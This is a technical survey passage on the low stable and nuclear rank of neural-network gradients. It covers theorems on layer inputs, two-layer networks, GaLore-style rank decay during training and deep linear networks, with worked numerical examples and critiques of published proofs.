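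Many language models have no bias vectors in most of their layers, so the average error need not be zero at the optimum. But when all the inputs share a large mean, changing the weights along that mean shifts every output by a similar amount, so the weights can largely substitute for a bias.

Measurements by Cao and colleagues on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, suggest that the mean is much stronger in the layer inputs than in the error vectors. The mean's share of the inputs generally grew during training, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The mean also stayed closely aligned with the inputs' leading singular direction, and the cosine between the two approached 0.99 in one late layer.

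*Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) found that backpropagated errors in untrained networks do not build up a shared direction. ReLU adds a positive mean at every layer in the forward pass, whereas the backward pass multiplies the errors by the activation function's derivative and the transposed weights. Because the layers' initial weights are independent, their contributions point in unrelated directions. Training makes the weights of different layers depend on one another, and it is an open question whether the result still holds then.

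### Similarity without a mean

The mean cannot explain every low stable rank. Tanh, an activation function that maps numbers smoothly into the range from −1 to 1, treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, so inputs distributed symmetrically around zero produce outputs with mean zero and no mean spike. Yet when Yang and colleagues measured networks of width 300 on small images, the stable rank was under 10 for both tanh and ReLU, far below the structureless value of 75.

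One possible explanation is that the error vectors lie close to a low-dimensional space. With the usual softmax and cross-entropy loss, the output errors of a ten-class classifier span at most nine dimensions. Backpropagation multiplies these errors by the transposed output weights and then by the derivative of tanh. When the inputs to tanh are small, its derivative is close to one, so the error vectors of the last hidden layer stay close to a nine-dimensional space.

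If these errors have equal variance in all nine dimensions, and the 300 input entries are independent with mean zero, the structureless formula applies with m = 9 and n = 300 and gives a stable rank of 6.5. Such errors alone would therefore bring the stable rank below 10. They would also make the gradient low rank by every measure, since nine directions would hold all of its energy, whereas a ReLU mean spike leaves a long tail of smaller singular values.

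Inputs can also share directions after their mean is removed. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) tests this in encoder and decoder language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, including Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM2. For chosen tokens, it takes a layer's activations from early checkpoints, subtracts their mean and finds the few directions along which they vary most. It reports that gradients from across training concentrated their energy in these directions. Because the activations were centred, a shared mean cannot fully explain the concentration.

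### Theorems on the stable rank of layer inputs

If the error vectors in a batch are perpendicular and equally long, K_δ is a multiple of the identity matrix. The singular values of G are then proportional to those of the input matrix H, so G and H have the same stable rank. Independent errors with no preferred direction give nearly the same result in large batches, provided the layer has many more outputs than the stable rank of its inputs. In both cases, results about the singular values of a layer's inputs also apply, at least approximately, to its gradients.

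Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove several such results about layer inputs, most of which depend on the size of the mean. If the mean direction holds a fraction c of the inputs' energy, the leading singular direction holds at least as much, so the stable rank is at most 1/c.

Their first theorem assumes that a ReLU layer receives independent standard Gaussian data. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the data, which is Gaussian with mean zero and some standard deviation t. After ReLU, the unit's output has mean t/√(2π) and mean square t²/2, so the squared mean is 1/π of the mean square for any weights, trained or untrained. With enough examples, the stable rank of the outputs is therefore at most slightly above π with high probability.

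A second theorem reverses these conditions. The data and all earlier weights can take any fixed values, but the newest layer must have random Gaussian weights. The limit is again about π. The theorem applies to realistic data and networks of any depth, but only before training.

Everett tested how close actual values come to such limits in untrained layers of width 256. GELU and SiLU in the table are smooth functions similar to ReLU.

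| Activation function | Mean's share of energy | Upper limit on stable rank | Stable rank measured by Everett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0.64 | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| ReLU | 0.32 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| GELU | 0.19 | 5.35 | 5.16 |
| SiLU | 0.12 | 8.33 | 7.86 |
| Tanh | 0 | none | 50.7 |

The limits are accurate to within 6%, so in these layers the mean accounts for nearly all of the leading direction.

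Davis and Drusvyatskiy bound the stable rank for trained weights at every depth only in networks that square each unit's output instead of applying ReLU. The bound does not depend on width, but it grows doubly exponentially with depth. Even for one hidden layer it exceeds 177,000, which is more than the width of any ordinary layer. The stable rank can never exceed the width, so the bound does not restrict it in networks of practical size. The stable ranks in their experiments were far smaller and did not grow this way with depth.

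In a transformer, the inputs to the first block depend on how often each token occurs. Each token is looked up in the embedding matrix by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These vectors are identical for the same token and perpendicular for different tokens, so a matrix with these vectors as columns has squared singular values equal to the token counts. Its stable rank is the total number of positions divided by the count of the most common token, or 1/p, where p is that token's frequency. In a small GPT-style model that Davis and Drusvyatskiy trained, the stable rank was about 26, so the most common token made up almost 4% of the text.

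If the embeddings start as random Gaussian vectors, the stable rank of the embedded text is at most slightly above 1/p. The true value is usually lower, because the embeddings of different tokens are not exactly perpendicular.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy bound the stable rank of these vectors in an untrained transformer with ReLU. In every block, the inputs to the second feedforward matrix, which come straight from ReLU, have a stable rank of at most 2π. For the normalised inputs to the attention layers and the first feedforward matrix, the bound is a constant times 1/p in the first block and grows at most with the square of the depth after that. These bounds don't depend on the width or the length of the text. The proof applies only at initialization, but in the small GPT-style model the stable ranks of these inputs also stayed low throughout training.

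A matrix with a low stable rank can still have a long tail of small singular values. Everett measured the vectors passed between blocks at the end of an untrained ReLU network with 512 feedforward blocks. One direction held 70% of their energy, so the stable rank was about 1.4. The other 30% was spread over so many directions that the entropy-based effective rank was near half the width.

The mean spike also depends on the design of the feedforward layer. Many recent language models use gated units such as SwiGLU, which multiply the output of one activation function by a second weighted sum of the same inputs. At initialization, that second factor is as likely to be negative as positive, so the product has a mean close to zero. Davis and Drusvyatskiy found no mean spike in an experiment with random SwiGLU features, and the stable rank grew in proportion to the width. In such models, a low-stable-rank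 gradient for the second feedforward matrix would need another cause, such as similar errors or structure in the data.

Frequent tokens affect the gradient through their errors as well as their inputs. When all occurrences of a token share one input, as in the first attention layer of a model without added position information, their outer products add up to a single outer product whose error vector is the sum of the individual errors. A token that makes up one twenty-sixth of 32,768 positions occurs about 1,260 times. The sum of its errors is about 35 times as long as one error if the errors are unrelated, and about 1,260 times as long if they are identical.

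*Spectra* (2026) shows both influences in the gradients of two full-size language models, Qwen3-0.6B and LLaMA3-8B. Reducing the effect of unequal token frequencies lowered the largest singular value by more than 25%, which removed over 43% of the energy in the leading direction. Shuffling the tokens within each sentence raised the leading singular values by up to 75%. Shuffling does not change how often any token occurs, so token frequency alone cannot explain the increase. The paper attributes it to the large errors the model makes when the word order no longer matches what it has learned.

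## Theorems on two-layer networks: when a full-batch gradient is close to rank one or two

Shared input directions and shared error directions can each create a spike in a batch gradient. For networks with one hidden layer, several theorems give the size of these spikes and bound the rest of the gradient.

### Why the first gradient is close to rank one

The simplest case is a network with a single output. It multiplies an input x of d numbers by a weight matrix W with m rows, applies an activation function σ to each result, and adds up the m hidden units with fixed coefficients:

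f(x) = γ (a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + a_m σ(w_m·x)).

Here wⱼ is the j-th row of W, and the constant γ sets the scale of the output. The theorems describe the gradient with respect to W over a full batch of N examples, as N, d and m grow in fixed proportions.

Let the residue rᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example i. For squared loss, it is the prediction minus the label. By the chain rule, the error vector of example i has entries

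δᵢⱼ = γ rᵢ aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ).

Only the last factor depends jointly on the example and the hidden unit. Suppose we replace it with its average over the data, μⱼ. Every error vector is then a multiple of the same vector a∘μ, whose entries are aⱼμⱼ, and the gradient becomes a single outer product:

G ≈ γ (a∘μ) ((r₁x₁ + … + r_N x_N)/N)ᵀ.

When the inputs have independent standard Gaussian entries and the weights are random, the deviations of σ′ from its average behave much like noise. The N × m matrix of averages has a singular value proportional to N, while the largest singular value of the matrix of deviations grows only as √N. The singular value of the gradient's rank-one part is therefore about √N times the largest singular value of the remainder.

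*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) proves that the gradient at the first step from random weights is close to rank one. With high probability, it differs from a rank-one matrix by at most a constant times (log N)²/√N, relative to the gradient's spectral norm, with the difference also measured in spectral norm (the largest singular value). The theorem assumes squared loss and a smooth activation function σ for which the average of zσ(z) is not zero when z is a standard Gaussian. Integration by parts shows that this average equals the average of σ′(z), so the condition ensures that the rank-one part does not vanish.

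Ba and colleagues choose γ so small that the untrained network's output is close to zero. The residues are then close to the negatives of the labels, and the leading input direction is the label-weighted average of the inputs. This average estimates the linear part of the function that generated the labels, with sampling noise. If the labels are exactly y = β·x for a unit vector β, the average has a squared length of about 1 + d/N. The part along β contributes about 1 and the noise about d/N, so noise makes up about half of the squared length when there are as many examples as dimensions.

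A large enough step along this direction adds a visible spike to the weight matrix. Ba and colleagues then refitted the output layer on new data. After a moderate step, the network predicted better than before but no better than the best linear model. With a learning rate that grows as the square root of the width, it could beat linear models on some targets.

### A small spectral error can hide much of the energy

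A bound on the spectral norm limits each singular value of the remainder, but not their combined energy (the sum of their squares). Suppose the rank-one part has singular value 1 and the remainder has N singular values of 1/√N. As N grows, the remainder's spectral norm tends to zero, but the remainder still holds half of the total energy.

A similar split occurs in the model itself. With tanh units and random ±1 labels unrelated to the inputs, the average derivative is 0.606, and its square, 0.367, is 79% of the mean squared derivative, 0.464. The rank-one part holds the same 79% share of the gradient's energy, however large the network, so the stable rank is about 1.3. Capturing 90% of the energy would take dozens more directions at a width of about 1,000, and proportionally more in larger networks. If the labels instead follow a linear function and N = d, the rank-one share rises to about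 88%.

Ba and colleagues' own estimates are consistent with this. They show that the gradient's spectral and Frobenius norms are of the same order, so its stable rank stays bounded as the network grows but need not be close to one. The nuclear rank can even grow in proportion to the width.

Davis and Drusvyatskiy prove a related result for a linear model trained on fixed random features. If the weights start at zero, the first gradient has a nuclear rank below a fixed constant. After one gradient step, the nuclear rank grows with the dimension, so a theorem about the first gradient may not apply to the second.

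### Data with one dominant direction

Real data usually vary more in some directions than in others. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, allow for this by adding a spike to the data:

xᵢ = bᵢ + N^ν zᵢ q.

The unit vector q is the same for all examples, and zᵢ is a standard Gaussian number. The bulk bᵢ is a Gaussian vector whose variances along its principal directions are 1, 2^−α, 3^−α and so on. With N = 750, d = 1,000 and α = 0, the direction q accounts for 0.5% of the data's variance at ν = 1/8, 12.5% at ν = 3/8 and 95% at ν = 3/4.

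The coefficients aⱼ are +1 or −1, each row of W has length one, and N is smaller than d. No single residue may be much larger than the rest. Splitting each input into bulk and spike, and each vector of derivatives into its average μ and a deviation sᵢ, gives four terms that add up exactly to the gradient:

| | Average derivative μ | Deviation sᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk bᵢ | S₁ = (γ/N) (a∘μ) (Σ rᵢbᵢ)ᵀ | E = (γ/N) Σ rᵢ(a∘sᵢ)bᵢᵀ |
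| Spike N^ν zᵢq | S₁₂ = (γN^ν/N) (Σ rᵢzᵢ) (a∘μ)qᵀ | S₂ = (γN^ν/N) (Σ rᵢzᵢ(a∘sᵢ)) qᵀ |

The residue term S₁ has rank one because all its error vectors are parallel, and the data-spike term S₂ has rank one because all its inputs are parallel to q. The interpolating term S₁₂ shares its output direction with S₁ and its input direction with S₂, so adding it to either one leaves a matrix of rank one. The sum of the three terms has rank at most two, and only E can have a higher rank.

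The relative sizes of these terms depend on ν. When α = 0, the size of S₁ is about γ√m times a typical residue. Relative to this, and ignoring logarithms, E is at most of order ‖W‖N^(ν−1/2), where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of the weights. S₂ is at most of order ‖W‖N^(2ν−1/2), with an extra factor N^ν because its inputs are that much larger along q. If ‖W‖ stays bounded, the limit for S₂ shrinks with N only when ν is below 1/4, and the limit for E only when ν is below 1/2. This gives three regimes:

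| Spike exponent | The gradient is close to | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| ν < 1/4 | Rank one: S₁ + S₁₂ | Smooth activation; W independent of the data; ‖W‖ log N much smaller than N^(1/2−ν−α/2) |
| 1/4 ≤ ν < 1/2 | Rank two: S₁ + S₁₂ + S₂ | The same, and S₂ must stand out from E |
| ν ≥ 1/2 | Rank one: S₁₂ + S₂, with input direction q | Residues sufficiently related to the spike, or S₂ must stand out from E |

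The condition on ‖W‖ limits how fast the bulk variances may fall. If ‖W‖ stays bounded, α must be below 1 − 2ν, which is 3/4 at ν = 1/8 but only 1/4 at ν = 3/8.

For ν < 1/4, the direction of the gradient depends on how strongly the vector of residues correlates with the vector of spike coordinates zᵢ. Sonthalia and colleagues write the cosine between the two vectors as d^(−β/2), so β is about 1 for unrelated vectors and smaller for related ones. If β is above 2ν + α, S₁ dominates. If β is below 2ν, S₁₂ dominates and the gradient's input direction is close to q, even though the data spike is weak. In their simulations, β was most often around 1.

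In the rank-two regime, S₂ stands out only if the derivative deviations have a large enough component along the vector with entries zᵢrᵢ. Multiplying all residues by a constant changes the published condition but not the ratio of S₂ to E, so the condition makes sense only when the vector of residues is scaled to length one. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, with random weights and α = 0, the condition amounts to the average of zᵢ²rᵢ staying away from zero. Residues with a non-zero mean usually satisfy this. If the residues average to zero and are unrelated to z, S₂ may not stand out from the remainder.

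For ν ≥ 1/2, the proof uses only the fact that σ′ is bounded. The theorem therefore covers ReLU, and the weights may depend on the data in any way, provided that the average derivatives μⱼ are bounded away from zero.

### Simulations and image data

Sonthalia and colleagues computed gradients for N = 750, d = 1,000 and m = 1,250, with labels that depend on three directions in the input. With tanh units and ν = 1/8, one singular value was clearly separated from the rest, and it corresponded to the residue direction. With Swish or softplus units and ν = 3/8, two singular values were separated from the rest. At ν = 3/4, the leading direction aligned with the data spike. This held for weights drawn at random, pulled towards q, made perpendicular to q or multiplied by a matrix computed from the data.

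The simulations are better evidence than the theorem at this size. For random weights, ‖W‖ is about 2.1, so at ν = 3/8 the bound on E is 2.1 × 750^(−1/8), or about 0.9 times the reference size, before including unknown constants. In the runs at ν = 3/8, the weights were partly aligned with q, which raised ‖W‖ to between 6 and 7 and the bound to about 3. With such weights the bound grows with N, so the theorem does not explain why two spikes appeared. Most of the experiments were single runs, and they compared singular values without reporting energy fractions.

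The checks on real images used 1,000 examples each. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the estimated ν was 0.78, and the gradient aligned with the data spike, as the theorem predicts. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a pretrained network first turned each image into 512 numbers. The estimates were ν = 0.36 and α = 0.6, and the residue term dominated.

Both datasets have more examples than dimensions, which violates the assumption N < d. The CIFAR-10 estimates also violate the condition on the bulk, which would require α below 0.29. Since an exponent describes how the spike grows with N, it cannot be determined from a single dataset of fixed size. The experiments show similar spikes outside the theorem's assumptions, but they are a weak test of where its conclusions stop holding.

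### ReLU and regularisation

The theorem for ν < 1/2 excludes ReLU because ReLU's derivative jumps from 0 to 1. If the data spike is strong compared with the bulk (2ν > 1 − α), the signs of zᵢ and wⱼ·q determine, for most units, whether the unit is active. The derivatives then deviate from their average by +½ or −½ in a rank-one pattern whose singular value is as large as that of the averages. This enlarges both S₂ and E, so S₁ is less prominent.

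Sonthalia and colleagues saw a much weaker residue spike with ReLU than with ELU, Swish or softplus at ν = 1/8 and α = 5/9. These values do not satisfy 2ν > 1 − α, so ReLU can weaken S₁ even without that condition.

The gradient G can have low rank even when E is large. In the limiting case where the spike alone determines which units are active, all units with positive wⱼ·q are active on the examples with positive zᵢ, and all other units are active on the remaining examples. The rows of G are parallel within each group of units, so G has rank at most two.

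Regularisers, which add a penalty or noise to discourage overfitting, change the balance between the terms:

- **Input noise** makes the bulk variances more equal, which strengthens S₁ relative to the data spike. In a ReLU simulation with ν = 1/8 and α = 8/9, noise of variance 0.25 brought the residue spike back. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the experiment used noise of variance 100.
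- **A Jacobian penalty**, which here penalises how strongly the output depends on the weights in W, adds another term aligned with q. Increasing it hid the residue spike and enlarged the data spike, both in simulations and on CIFAR-10.
- **Weight decay** adds λW to the gradient. It cannot hide the spikes if λ‖W‖ is much smaller than γ√m, but it hides both if λ‖W‖ is much larger than γ√m N^ν.

Weight decay again shows the difference between spectral norm and energy. With γ = 1/√m, the spikes in the gradient have singular values of order one. For λ = 0.1 and random weights of the simulated size, the largest singular value of λW is only about 0.2. But W has 1,250 rows of length one, so the energy of λW is 0.01 × 1,250 = 12.5. A spike can therefore be well above the singular values of λW while holding only a small fraction of the energy.

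### Networks with K outputs

In a linear network with K outputs, the gradient has rank at most K. With activation functions, the gradient is still close to a matrix of rank at most K if their derivatives are nearly the same for all examples.

In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) study networks that start from small weights. The first-layer matrix has perpendicular columns of length ε, the output weights stay fixed, and the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and with equal variance in every direction. When ε is small, every hidden unit receives an input near zero, where the derivative of a smooth activation function is almost constant. All but the K largest singular values of the first gradient are then at most of order ε.

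The experiment with K = 4, d = 64, m = 72 and N = 1,000 used values of ε from 0.001 to 0.1. With the smooth function GELU, the 60 smallest singular values shrank in proportion to ε. With ReLU, they were comparable in size to the top four and did not shrink with ε, because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a small positive number does not change the unit's derivative.

This result also implies that the d − K smaller singular values together hold energy of order at most (d − K)ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough. But such a small ε makes the network nearly linear. With ε = 0.01, the inputs to the hidden units are typically around 0.0003, and GELU is almost a straight line over so small a range.

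The main theorem of Xu and colleagues extends this to full-batch gradient descent. It bounds how far each step can move the weights outside a fixed set of about 2K input and 2K output directions. The bound includes the gradient's (K + 1)th singular value, so the theorem shows low-rank training only while the gradient stays close to rank K. They prove that the gradient is close to rank K at the first step, but for later steps they rely on assumptions that they checked in small networks.

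### How far the assumptions are from a language model

The clearest obstacle to applying these theorems to language models is the number of outputs, K. A language model usually has far more outputs than its layers are wide, so a limit of K or 2K directions does not restrict the gradients of those layers. Its error vectors also pass back through many layers of trained weights and attention, whereas the theorems use one fixed output layer.

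The data assumptions also fail. Sonthalia and colleagues require N < d, but the earlier minibatch has 32,768 inputs to a layer of width 4,096. Those inputs are not independent Gaussian vectors, because tokens repeat and positions in the same text influence one another. The Gaussian model also has mean zero, but inputs to language-model layers often share a large mean. If we replace the random coordinates zᵢ with a constant, S₁₂ becomes proportional to the average residue, so it is zero when that average is zero.

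Other restrictions have weakened since 2022. Sonthalia and colleagues allow unequal variances, several loss functions, both common choices of γ, and weights that are not random. For ν ≥ 1/2, the weights may also depend on the data. For smaller spikes, they must be independent of the current batch, which rules out repeated full-batch training on the same examples. Training that uses each example only once meets this requirement, because the weights then depend only on earlier batches.

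The remaining conditions may fail as the weights change. With tanh units and ν = 3/4, Sonthalia and colleagues found that the average derivative stayed away from zero only at the first step. Large inputs push tanh into its flat regions, where the derivative is close to zero. This weakens S₁ and S₁₂. Sonthalia and colleagues expect the data spike to remain dominant because of S₂.

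## Theory of how gradient rank changes during training

The theorems in the previous section mostly describe the first training step. Later gradients differ because the network has already learned part of its task. The error shrinks faster along some directions in weight space than along others, and the gradient along each direction shrinks with it, so the rank of the gradient can change during training even when the data stay the same.

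### Why slow components outlast fast ones

*GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known analysis of how gradient rank changes during training. It studies "reversible" networks, whose output is a matrix times the input, where the matrix may depend on the input. Networks of linear layers and ReLUs without biases have this property because ReLU multiplies each number by 0 or 1.

Let h be the input to a layer with weights W, and let J be the matrix that turns the layer's output into the network's output. The prediction is then JWh. For squared loss with target y, the negative gradient from one example is

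Jᵀ(y − JWh)hᵀ = Jᵀyhᵀ − (JᵀJ)W(hhᵀ).

Zhao and colleagues write G for the negative gradient, which has the same singular values as the gradient. Averaged over a batch, it has the form

G = (1/N) Σᵢ (Aᵢ − BᵢWCᵢ),

where Aᵢ = Jᵢᵀyᵢhᵢᵀ, Bᵢ = JᵢᵀJᵢ and Cᵢ = hᵢhᵢᵀ.

The argument assumes that all the matrices Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ stay fixed from some step onwards. Adding ηG to W then changes the next gradient by −(η/N) Σᵢ BᵢGCᵢ, which depends only on the current gradient. If we flatten G into a vector g, each step is

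gₜ₊₁ = (I − ηS)gₜ, where S = (1/N) Σᵢ Cᵢ ⊗ Bᵢ.

The Kronecker product ⊗ combines multiplication by Bᵢ on the left and Cᵢ on the right into a single matrix acting on g. Each eigenvector of S is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue κ is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Each step multiplies the gradient's component along that direction by 1 − ηκ, so the components along the directions with the least curvature shrink most slowly.

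Let κ₁ < κ₂ be the two smallest distinct curvatures. Let G_slow be the part of the initial gradient that lies in the eigenspace of κ₁, and let G_rest be everything else. The lemma of Zhao and colleagues bounds the stable rank after t steps:

stable rank(Gₜ) ≤ stable rank(G_slow) + [(1 − ηκ₂)/(1 − ηκ₁)]²ᵗ × (energy of G_rest)/σ₁(G_slow)².

The fraction in square brackets is below one, so the last term decays exponentially and the limit is the stable rank of G_slow. The step size must be small enough that the fast components do not overshoot, and ηκ ≤ 1 in every direction is sufficient.

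The proof also needs each singular component of G_slow to lie in the slowest eigenspace, a condition the lemma omits. Without it, the bound can fail at early steps. For example, if G_slow is diagonal with entries 2 and 1, and G_rest is diagonal with entries −0.2 and 0.4, the initial stable rank is 1.6 but the bound is 1.3. The limit is still correct if G_slow is not zero.

### The rank can rise before it falls

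For example, suppose a diagonal gradient has three components, or modes, that start at 10, 3 and 1 and have curvatures of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. With a step size of 0.5, each step multiplies the components by 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, respectively. The loss in a mode with gradient g and curvature κ is g²/(2κ).

| Step | Gradient in the three modes | Stable rank | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 3, 1 | 1.10 | 100% |
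| 3 | 1.25, 1.27, 0.86 | 2.43 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.60 | 1.08 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 0.00001, 0.01, 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.0% |

The stable rank starts low because the fastest mode also has the largest gradient. After three steps, that mode's gradient has fallen to the level of the others, and the stable rank has more than doubled. The slowest mode dominates only later.

This rise is consistent with the lemma because the lemma's bound is very loose early in training. At step 3 the bound is about 27, although a 3 × 3 matrix cannot have a stable rank above 3. By step 20 the bound is 1.01, but the loss has already fallen by 99%. The gradient is nearly rank one at both the start and end of training, but its leading direction is different, so a subspace chosen at step 0 would miss what remains to be learned at step 20.

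### What the corollaries establish

The gradient in the example tends to rank one because its slowest component is a single outer product. Zhao and colleagues prove this when the slowest eigenspace is one-dimensional and its eigenvector, reshaped into a matrix, has rank one. The second condition matters because an eigenvector can be reshaped into a matrix of any rank, including the identity matrix, which has full rank.

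Their more general corollary gives a much weaker bound. If the layer inputs span only N′ of the n input dimensions and every Bᵢ has full rank, the stable rank eventually falls to n/2 or below. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, that limit is 2,048. Even a pure-noise gradient would satisfy it, since its stable rank in a square layer of this width is about 1,024.

The proof of this corollary also has a gap. It takes the slowest directions to be those perpendicular to every layer input, where the curvature is zero, and bounds the rank of G_slow by n − N′. But each row of the gradient is a combination of the layer inputs, so it has no component in those directions. G_slow is therefore zero, which makes the lemma's bound undefined. This always happens under the corollary's assumptions, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a rare failure case that does not occur in practical training.

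The conclusion itself can be false. One counterexample is a linear layer with ten inputs and ten outputs, trained on nine examples whose input vectors are mutually perpendicular and have length one. If the targets equal the inputs and the weights start at zero, the gradient has nine equal nonzero singular values. They all shrink at the same rate, so the stable rank stays at nine, above the claimed limit of five.

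*AdaRankGrad* (Refael, Svirsky and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim, with no condition on the slowest eigenspace. Its lemma states that in any reversible network trained with plain SGD, the share of the gradient's energy outside the top singular direction decays exponentially to zero. The proof replaces the largest singular value of G_slow with its Frobenius norm, but the two are equal only when G_slow has rank one, so the proof assumes its conclusion.

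Linear regression gives a counterexample. Suppose three uncorrelated inputs have mean squares 1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the correct weight matrix is the identity. If training starts from zero weights, the gradient in the first direction soon disappears, leaving two equal singular values. Half of the energy then stays outside the top direction however long training continues. Exact ties like this are unusual in real data. Without the tie, the gradient in this example would eventually approach rank one, but nearly equal curvatures can delay that for a very long time.

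Refael and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model, on the GLUE language tasks. At the first step on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, the top direction of one feedforward gradient held 50% of its energy and the top two held 90%. Decay during fine-tuning cannot explain this low rank, because it was already present at the first step. A likelier cause is that MRPC has only two answers, so the output errors of all examples lie along a single line.

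The AdaRankGrad training method keeps just enough gradient directions to retain a chosen share of the gradient's energy. Across eight tasks, the number of directions averaged between 3.65 and 3.91 in runs that started with four, and between 5.33 and 7.77 in runs that started with eight. These averages depend on the chosen share. They are consistent with a gradual decline in the number of directions, but the method still kept several for most of training.

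### How long the matrices stay fixed

In a real network, the matrices Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ change as other layers train. The layer input h depends on all earlier weights, so Cᵢ changes with them. J depends on the later weights and on which ReLU units are active, so Aᵢ and Bᵢ change with those. Zhao and colleagues argue that the matrices can stay roughly constant for some time. The lemma applies only if the slow component dominates before they change much, and how quickly it does so depends on the gap between the two smallest curvatures. The matrices may stay roughly constant only briefly, given the drift that Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko observed within 100 steps.

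Minibatches cause a separate problem because each one has its own examples and therefore its own Aᵢ, Bᵢ and Cᵢ. The average gradient over all data may shrink towards its slowest-decaying component, but sampling noise need not shrink with it, so the rank of a minibatch gradient late in training may mostly reflect the noise.

The formula for G is also only approximate for cross-entropy loss. Zhao and colleagues require the logits, the network's outputs before softmax, to be much smaller than √K for K classes, and √K is about 224 for a vocabulary of 50,000. This condition is too weak, because their derivation replaces eˣ with 1 + x + x²/2, which at x = 10 gives 61 instead of 22,026. The approximation is accurate only when the logits are well below one, which means nearly equal probabilities for all tokens. That is realistic only near the start of training, whereas the lemma describes what happens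 after many steps.

Transformers are not reversible networks, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They give a separate argument for the first matrix of each feedforward layer.

### Deep linear networks

Balzano and colleagues present an exact result for deep linear networks that allows all the layers to change at once. The network has L square layers of width d, and full-batch gradient descent trains it so that the product of its weight matrices fits a target matrix Φ of rank r. The inputs are whitened, and each weight matrix starts as ε times an orthogonal matrix, so all its singular values equal ε.

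At the first step, the gradient of the squared loss for any layer with weights W is

G = ε²⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾W − QᵀΦRᵀ,

where Q is the product of all later weight matrices and R the product of all earlier ones. The second term has rank at most r. It is zero on a (d − r)-dimensional space of inputs, and its transpose is zero on a (d − r)-dimensional space of outputs. At least d − 2r of those inputs are mapped by W into those outputs. In these d − 2r directions, the gradient merely rescales W.

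The theorem shows that this separation lasts throughout training. In each layer, d − 2r singular values remain equal to one another and their singular directions do not change, while learning happens in the remaining 2r dimensions. If 2r is at least d, the theorem imposes no restriction.

The gradient can still have full rank, and whether its tail is small depends on ε. With three layers, the target contributes singular values equal to ε² times those of Φ, while each of the d − 2r tail directions has singular value ε⁵. If the nonzero singular values of Φ are one and ε = 0.1, the target contributes singular values of 0.01 and the tail singular values are 0.00001, so the first gradient is almost exactly rank r. If ε = 1, every tail singular value is one and the largest singular value is at most two, so the stable rank is at least seven for d = 30 and r = 3.

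The tail can become more important late in training. Let ρ be the shared singular value of the weights in the tail directions. In a three-layer network without weight decay and with the same ε in every layer, each step multiplies ρ by 1 − ηρ⁴. This decay slows as ρ shrinks, so the tail of the gradient falls only as a power of the number of steps. The errors in the learned directions shrink exponentially once the network has nearly fitted Φ, so the d − 2r equal tail directions can come to dominate the remaining gradient. This network is reversible, and the slowest-decaying component of its gradient has high rank.

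A low-rank target and orthogonal starting weights are strong assumptions, and Balzano and colleagues note that no complete extension to nonlinear networks exists yet. The theorem of Xu, Yaras and colleagues in the previous section is a partial extension, for smooth activation functions and small starting weights.

### When the nuclear rank grows

In the fixed-feature model of Davis and Drusvyatskiy, the gradient's nuclear rank starts below a fixed constant and then grows. They also prove that it can stay high for much of training. The model trains one layer by squared loss on features h, with targets W\*h for some matrix W\*. Let M be the average of hhᵀ. If the weights start at zero, the gradient after t steps is

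Gₜ = −W\*(I − ηM)ᵗM.

Apart from the sign, this is Zhao and colleagues' formula with every Bᵢ equal to the identity. Along an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue κ, the gradient is proportional to κ(1 − ηκ)ᵗ, so when κ is large, the gradient starts large but decays fast.

In the simplest version of the theorem, M has one eigenvalue proportional to the dimension d, and the others lie between two positive constants. Random ReLU features of Gaussian data have this structure because of their shared mean. With a step size of 1/(cκ_max), where κ_max is the largest eigenvalue and c ≥ 1, the large component shrinks to the size of the others after a number of steps proportional to log d.

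From then on, if W\* is a random Gaussian matrix, the nuclear rank is proportional to d for a number of steps proportional to d. It stays above d^0.99, or d to any other exponent below one, for a number of steps proportional to d log d. Gradient descent also needs about d log d steps to reach a fixed relative accuracy, so this period is a constant fraction of the run. The initial phase can take longer if there are several large eigenvalues of different orders of magnitude.

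A numerical example shows how this fits with the result of Zhao and colleagues. Let M have one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 others evenly spaced between 0.5 and 1.5. Let W\* be the identity and let the step size be 1/2,000.

| Step | Stable rank | Nuclear rank | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.1 | 514 | 50% |
| 10 | 483 | 924 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 703 | 975 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 148 | 512 | 0.02% |
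| 2.3 million | 1.1 | 1.9 | practically zero |

The large component halves at every step, and within ten steps it no longer stands out. The other components shrink slowly and at similar rates, so both ranks stay high for thousands of steps. The component that shrinks slowest dominates only after about 2.3 million steps, when the gradient has fallen to roughly 10⁻²⁵⁰ of its initial size. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient would have become zero long before that. Davis and Drusvyatskiy's result therefore describes the long middle period of this process, when most of the remaining learning happens, and Zhao and colleagues' result describes the limit after many more steps.

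The growth also depends on the rank of W\*, the weights the layer has to learn. The gradient Gₜ is W\* times another matrix, so its rank cannot exceed that of W\*. If W\* had rank five, the gradient would have rank at most five throughout training. A random Gaussian W\* almost surely has full rank, so the layer has something to learn in every direction.

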